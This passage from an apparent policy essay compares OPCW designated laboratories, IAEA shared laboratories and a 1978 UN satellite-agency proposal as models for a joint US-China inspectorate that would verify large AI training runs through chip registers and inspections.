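The OPCW seems to punish a false positive more than missed chemicals. Romania's laboratory got a D, a C and a B in its last three tests and is still on the list, though probably suspended. Treating false positives more severely makes sense, because they could lead to sanctions against an innocent state. They are also rare. Laboratories submitted 69 reports in the three tests that the OPCW evaluated between March 2025 and March 2026, and only Algeria's contained a false positive. That suggests a specificity of about 99%, although one error is too few for a precise estimate.

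Algeria now needs three good results in a row again. It skipped the test that ended in March 2026, and the OPCW runs about two tests a year, so Algeria can't return to the list before about August 2027.

### The other laboratories in Africa

Since 2019 the OPCW has run two projects for selected African laboratories, with money from Britain and Germany. The British-funded project also covers Latin America, and its stated goal is a designated laboratory in Africa. In early 2022 VERIFIN coached 13 people from Kenya and Nigeria for two months, using practice samples it had prepared (OPCW, 2022). By May 2023 the project was helping six laboratories in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, and five of them had taken further tests and improved, according to the OPCW (2023). In March 2024 six chemists from Kenya and Nigeria spent a week at the OPCW's own laboratory centre (OPCW, 2024).

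The OPCW publishes the test results, but its announcements of these projects list only the donors and not the amounts they gave, so readers can't use them to work out what a designation costs.

| Laboratory | Test ending March 2025 | Test ending August 2025 | Test ending March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria, gendarmerie | B | F | Did not take part |
| Nigeria, food and drug regulator | D | C | B |
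| South Africa, Protechnik | C | Withdrew | B |
| Morocco, gendarmerie | Did not take part | C | C |
| Romania, defence laboratory | D | C | B |
| Slovakia, military laboratory | C | B | A |

Nigeria's steady improvement is real, but it is only weak evidence that the training caused it. Romania was not in the project, and its ratings rose in exactly the same way. Of the nine laboratories that took all three tests for a rating, eight did better in the last than in the first. The last test was probably easier, or laboratories learn by taking tests whether or not a donor trains them. After its B, Nigeria needed A's in its next two tests to qualify.

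By March 2026 the British-funded project had not reached its goal. Kenya's laboratory, whose staff had received training since at least 2022, was still taking the test as an unrated trial.

Brazil's army laboratory did better. It became the first designated laboratory in Latin America in 2021 and was still on the list in 2026. The OPCW trusted it to evaluate the other participants' results in the test that ended in March 2025. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down has kept its designation for 25 years, according to Dstl, the government agency that runs it. So a national laboratory can last if its government keeps paying for it, but a foreign donor's project usually ends before the government has made a habit of doing so.

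The network has grown outside Africa. In July 2019 it had 22 laboratories in 18 states, and four of the laboratories were suspended (OPCW, 2019). In March 2026 it had 29, also with four suspended, so the number able to take real samples rose from 18 to 25.

### What a national laboratory costs per case

The cost per case of a national laboratory depends heavily on what else the laboratory does. Suppose a laboratory costs €1 million a year and its country has one suspected chemical attack every ten years. If the laboratory did nothing else, each case would cost €10 million. If 20 such countries instead shared a larger laboratory that cost €4 million a year, it would handle two cases a year at €2 million each.

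But if the national laboratory spent nine-tenths of its time on medicines, pesticides and customs work, only a tenth of its cost would be for weapons investigations. Each case would then cost €1 million, less than in the shared laboratory. These figures are invented, but they suggest that donors should choose laboratories that are already busy, since one equipped only for chemical weapons will have little to do between tests. Examples are Nigeria's food and drug regulator and the government chemists of Kenya and Tanzania, which need working instruments and trained staff every day.

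A national laboratory is also useful without a designation. Its chemists can tell doctors within hours what a patient has probably inhaled, test the host state's portion of a sample after foreign laboratories report their results, and explain those results to ministers. In 2024 the OPCW began training African staff to maintain laboratory equipment, which may do more to keep a laboratory working than more training for the designation tests.

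### Sharing laboratories

The OPCW's own laboratory, which splits the samples, moved into the Centre for Chemistry and Technology, which opened near The Hague in 2023. Governments and the EU funded the centre's cost of about €34 million through voluntary contributions. Divided among the 193 parties, that is about €176,000 each, less than the price of many advanced mass spectrometers. Diplomat Magazine (2020) reported that Algeria gave €15,000. A larger contribution would not have given Algeria more votes in the OPCW.

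A shared laboratory can also be used for training. In October 2025 the centre ran a course for chemists from any member state who wanted to prepare for the proficiency tests, according to the OPCW (2025). The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue *OPCW institutional documents* lists an October 2026 invitation for African states to apply for a 2027 fellowship at the centre on analysing toxins. Fellows learn on instruments that their own governments do not have to buy or repair, but they may not have similar ones at home.

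The IAEA depends even more on shared laboratories. At Seibersdorf, near Vienna, its staff analyse samples of uranium and plutonium, as well as cloths that inspectors have wiped over surfaces inside nuclear plants. A few particles on a cloth can reveal how highly uranium was enriched there. Member states pay for the laboratories through the IAEA's budget, and some made additional voluntary contributions when the IAEA modernised the site in the 2010s for about €80 million.

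The IAEA also sends parts of these samples to a network of about two dozen laboratories in its member states. It picks the laboratories and hides where each sample came from, so an analyst who wanted to help or harm a particular country would not know which result to change.

Sharing forensic capacity can help an accused state. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium in Iran, and Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment. The IAEA later examined similar parts from Pakistan, and by 2005 its results largely supported Iran's explanation. Few governments would have accepted the same conclusion from an Iranian laboratory.

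In both systems, an international secretariat chooses the laboratory, rather than the accuser or the accused. But if several governments withdrew their laboratories during a crisis, the secretariat would have to rely more on its own.

### Sharing observation

In 1978 French President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing proposed to the UN General Assembly that states also share satellite surveillance, through an international agency that would monitor disarmament agreements and crises. The United States and the Soviet Union had extensive networks of spy satellites, and most other governments had to rely on their accounts of what the images showed.

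A group of experts studied the idea for the UN and reported in 1981. They considered the agency technically feasible and saw no legal obstacle to it. They proposed to build it in three stages: a centre where analysts would interpret images that states supplied, then ground stations to receive satellite data directly, and finally the agency's own satellites. They estimated that it would cost well under 1% of the world's yearly spending on arms. That spending was around $500 billion, so 1% of it would have been several times the UN's regular budget.

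The agency never came into being because neither superpower supported it. Each already had its own images and would have lost some of its advantage if everyone could see such images. Critics also asked who would choose the targets and interpret the pictures, and what the agency would do before there was a treaty for it to verify.

Parts of the idea have since succeeded elsewhere. The Western European Union, a defence organisation, opened a satellite centre near Madrid in the early 1990s, and the EU later took it over. Its analysts interpret images for member governments, much as the experts had proposed for the first stage. The Test-Ban Treaty's network of monitoring stations is another example. The states that supplied the technology supported both systems. Commercial images have made a UN satellite less necessary.

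| | Cost | Speed | Independence | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratory | The state pays for instruments, staff and tests; low per case only if the laboratory has other work | About ten years to build in Algeria, then results within days | Free of foreign laboratories, but not of its own government | 13 to 20 months in Algeria, 25 years so far in Britain |
| Shared laboratory | Small for each member | Available now, but samples have to travel | Free of the accuser and the accused, if the secretariat chooses well | As long as members keep paying |
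| Shared observation | High for satellites, low for a centre that interprets images | Years to build, then continuous | Strong if members choose targets jointly | Depends on the states that supply the technology |

### What each side wants

States with few laboratories have a claim to help under Article XI of the CWC and Article X of the BWC, which commit the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Many developing countries say that richer states enforce the prohibitions strictly but neglect this promise and restrict exports of equipment that could be used to make weapons. They also want an equal part in verification. A state that always sends its samples abroad does not learn to judge the reports it receives.

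Donors want reliable results soon because they have to justify the money to their own parliaments, and passed tests are easy to count. The British-funded project therefore concentrated on the methods needed to pass proficiency tests. Donors also worry that instruments or skills could end up in a weapons programme, and they prefer to keep control over what they export.

Both positions are reasonable, and the disagreement has had serious consequences. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, writes that the dispute over export controls, among other disputes, helped defeat the BWC's verification protocol (2026, in *Proving the Negative*).

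Each side also fears dependence on a rival. A government accused by Washington may not want an American laboratory to analyse its soil. A donor may worry that if it doesn't equip a laboratory, a competitor will, and will gain influence over the staff. Neither a national laboratory nor a shared one removes this fear entirely, since even national laboratories need foreign instruments, spare parts and reference data.

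Most of the dispute is about who participates rather than about chemistry, and participation is easier to share than laboratories are. The OPCW could let scientists from states without laboratories help prepare test samples, evaluate results and audit how the director-general chooses laboratories. They could do this without knowing which country a sample came from.

States cannot share the work of collecting samples, so donors also have to train people in each state. The OPCW (2025) reported that people from 46 African states had taken part in its capacity-building activities, including 26 events specifically for Africa. Such broad programmes are unlikely to produce a designated laboratory, but for most states a few trained samplers would be more useful than another laboratory elsewhere on the continent.

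### A joint inspectorate for AI

Daley's proposal for AI resembles a shared laboratory. The United States and China would agree to declare any training run above a set amount of compute. National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and data centre operators to keep records that show any tampering. A technical secretariat run jointly by both governments would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when they did not match.

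Such a secretariat would solve part of the problem for a state with few AI specialists. The state could supply its chip register and electricity data and leave the analysis to the secretariat. If 30 host states each built a team a quarter the size of Britain's AI Security Institute, they would need about 750 specialists in total. A joint body might serve all of them with 100.

But in Daley's simplified case the secretariat answers only to Washington and Beijing. He notes that a real system would need the cooperation of other states that host chips. Those states have more bargaining power than France and its supporters had in 1978, because the superpowers could photograph any country from orbit without permission, but nobody can open a server in a Malaysian data centre without Malaysia's consent or a legal right to enter. In return for access, host states could ask for seats on the governing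 body and places on the inspection teams.

Verification tools that any party can inspect would protect states that cannot build their own. Starting in 2007, Britain and Norway tried something similar for nuclear warheads. They jointly designed a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light, so an inspector can confirm what is inside without learning how the weapon works. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could examine the design because it helped make it.

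An AI agreement could require its monitoring devices' designs and code to be public and let each party take devices at random for testing. A state without engineers could send the devices it takes to a country it trusts. This would work best for finding a flaw present in every device, since examining one could be enough, and less well for finding a few altered devices among thousands.

Mixed teams of inspectors would spread knowledge and make a biased report harder to write. An inspector from a state with few specialists could count chips, check seals and read meters from the start, and learn to interpret logs by working beside an expert. Each team would need at least two people who could read code, from different sides of the dispute, because the other members would have to trust a single expert.

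### Which lessons carry over to AI

The OPCW's testing method would also work well for computing clusters. Organisers could run computations of known size on a test cluster, leave some undeclared, and see which teams find them. They would also need clusters with no undeclared computations, to measure false alarms. As with the laboratories, the results should be published by team or institution, not by country.

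Joint practice before a treaty is also a useful model. Daley points out that an international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the Test-Ban Treaty's negotiators later used. He argues that for AI, this work would need short cycles that participants can revise, and that it could start with national or unofficial exercises. Inviting a few officials from host states to those exercises would cost little.

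The OPCW's system of sharing samples is harder to copy. A state can send a bag of soil abroad with little risk of revealing secrets, but a training log can show how a company builds its models or how quickly a country can mobilise computing power. Daley warns of a vicious circle in which states restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and other states then demand more access. He wants monitors to pass on only what the agreement requires and to let the inspected party check what they collected, but he concedes that nobody has shown this can work against a determined state.

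An AI inspectorate would also need to respond much faster than the chemical and biological missions did. The UN team reached Mozambique 56 days after the government's first request. At that pace, even inspectors requested on the first day of a 100-day training run would arrive when it was more than half finished. Daley notes that a system that detects a violation only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. The secretariat would therefore need monitors or resident staff already in place.

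A laboratory can spend ten years learning to analyse chemical samples because the chemistry changes slowly. Sarin leaves behind the same substances as it did in 1997. But between 2014 and 2024, while Algeria was preparing for designation, Nvidia brought out at least four generations of data centre chips. A national AI laboratory that took ten years to build would be designed for equipment that data centres had already replaced. With each new generation of chips, inspectors would have to requalify and the agreement's budget would have to pay for new test equipment.

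Finally, AI expertise is mostly in private companies, whereas governments own most of the OPCW's designated laboratories. A joint secretariat would have to hire people from the firms it inspects, probably for lower pay, and they might want to go back. The OPCW normally limits its staff to seven years' service and has lost experienced inspectors as a result. For AI, a shorter limit could be an advantage, because recent knowledge would be more useful than long service. The secretariat would need rules that keep staff from inspecting their former employers and delay their return to those firms.

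Even with a good secretariat, each state would need a few people of its own to keep the chip register, preserve logs and admit inspectors under national law. They would also have to read the secretariat's report and ask what it could have missed. That task is political as well as technical, as Daley's example from 1963 shows. In talks on banning nuclear tests, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept and did not come from seismologists. A state that cannot estimate that uncertainty itself will have to accept another government's number of inspections.
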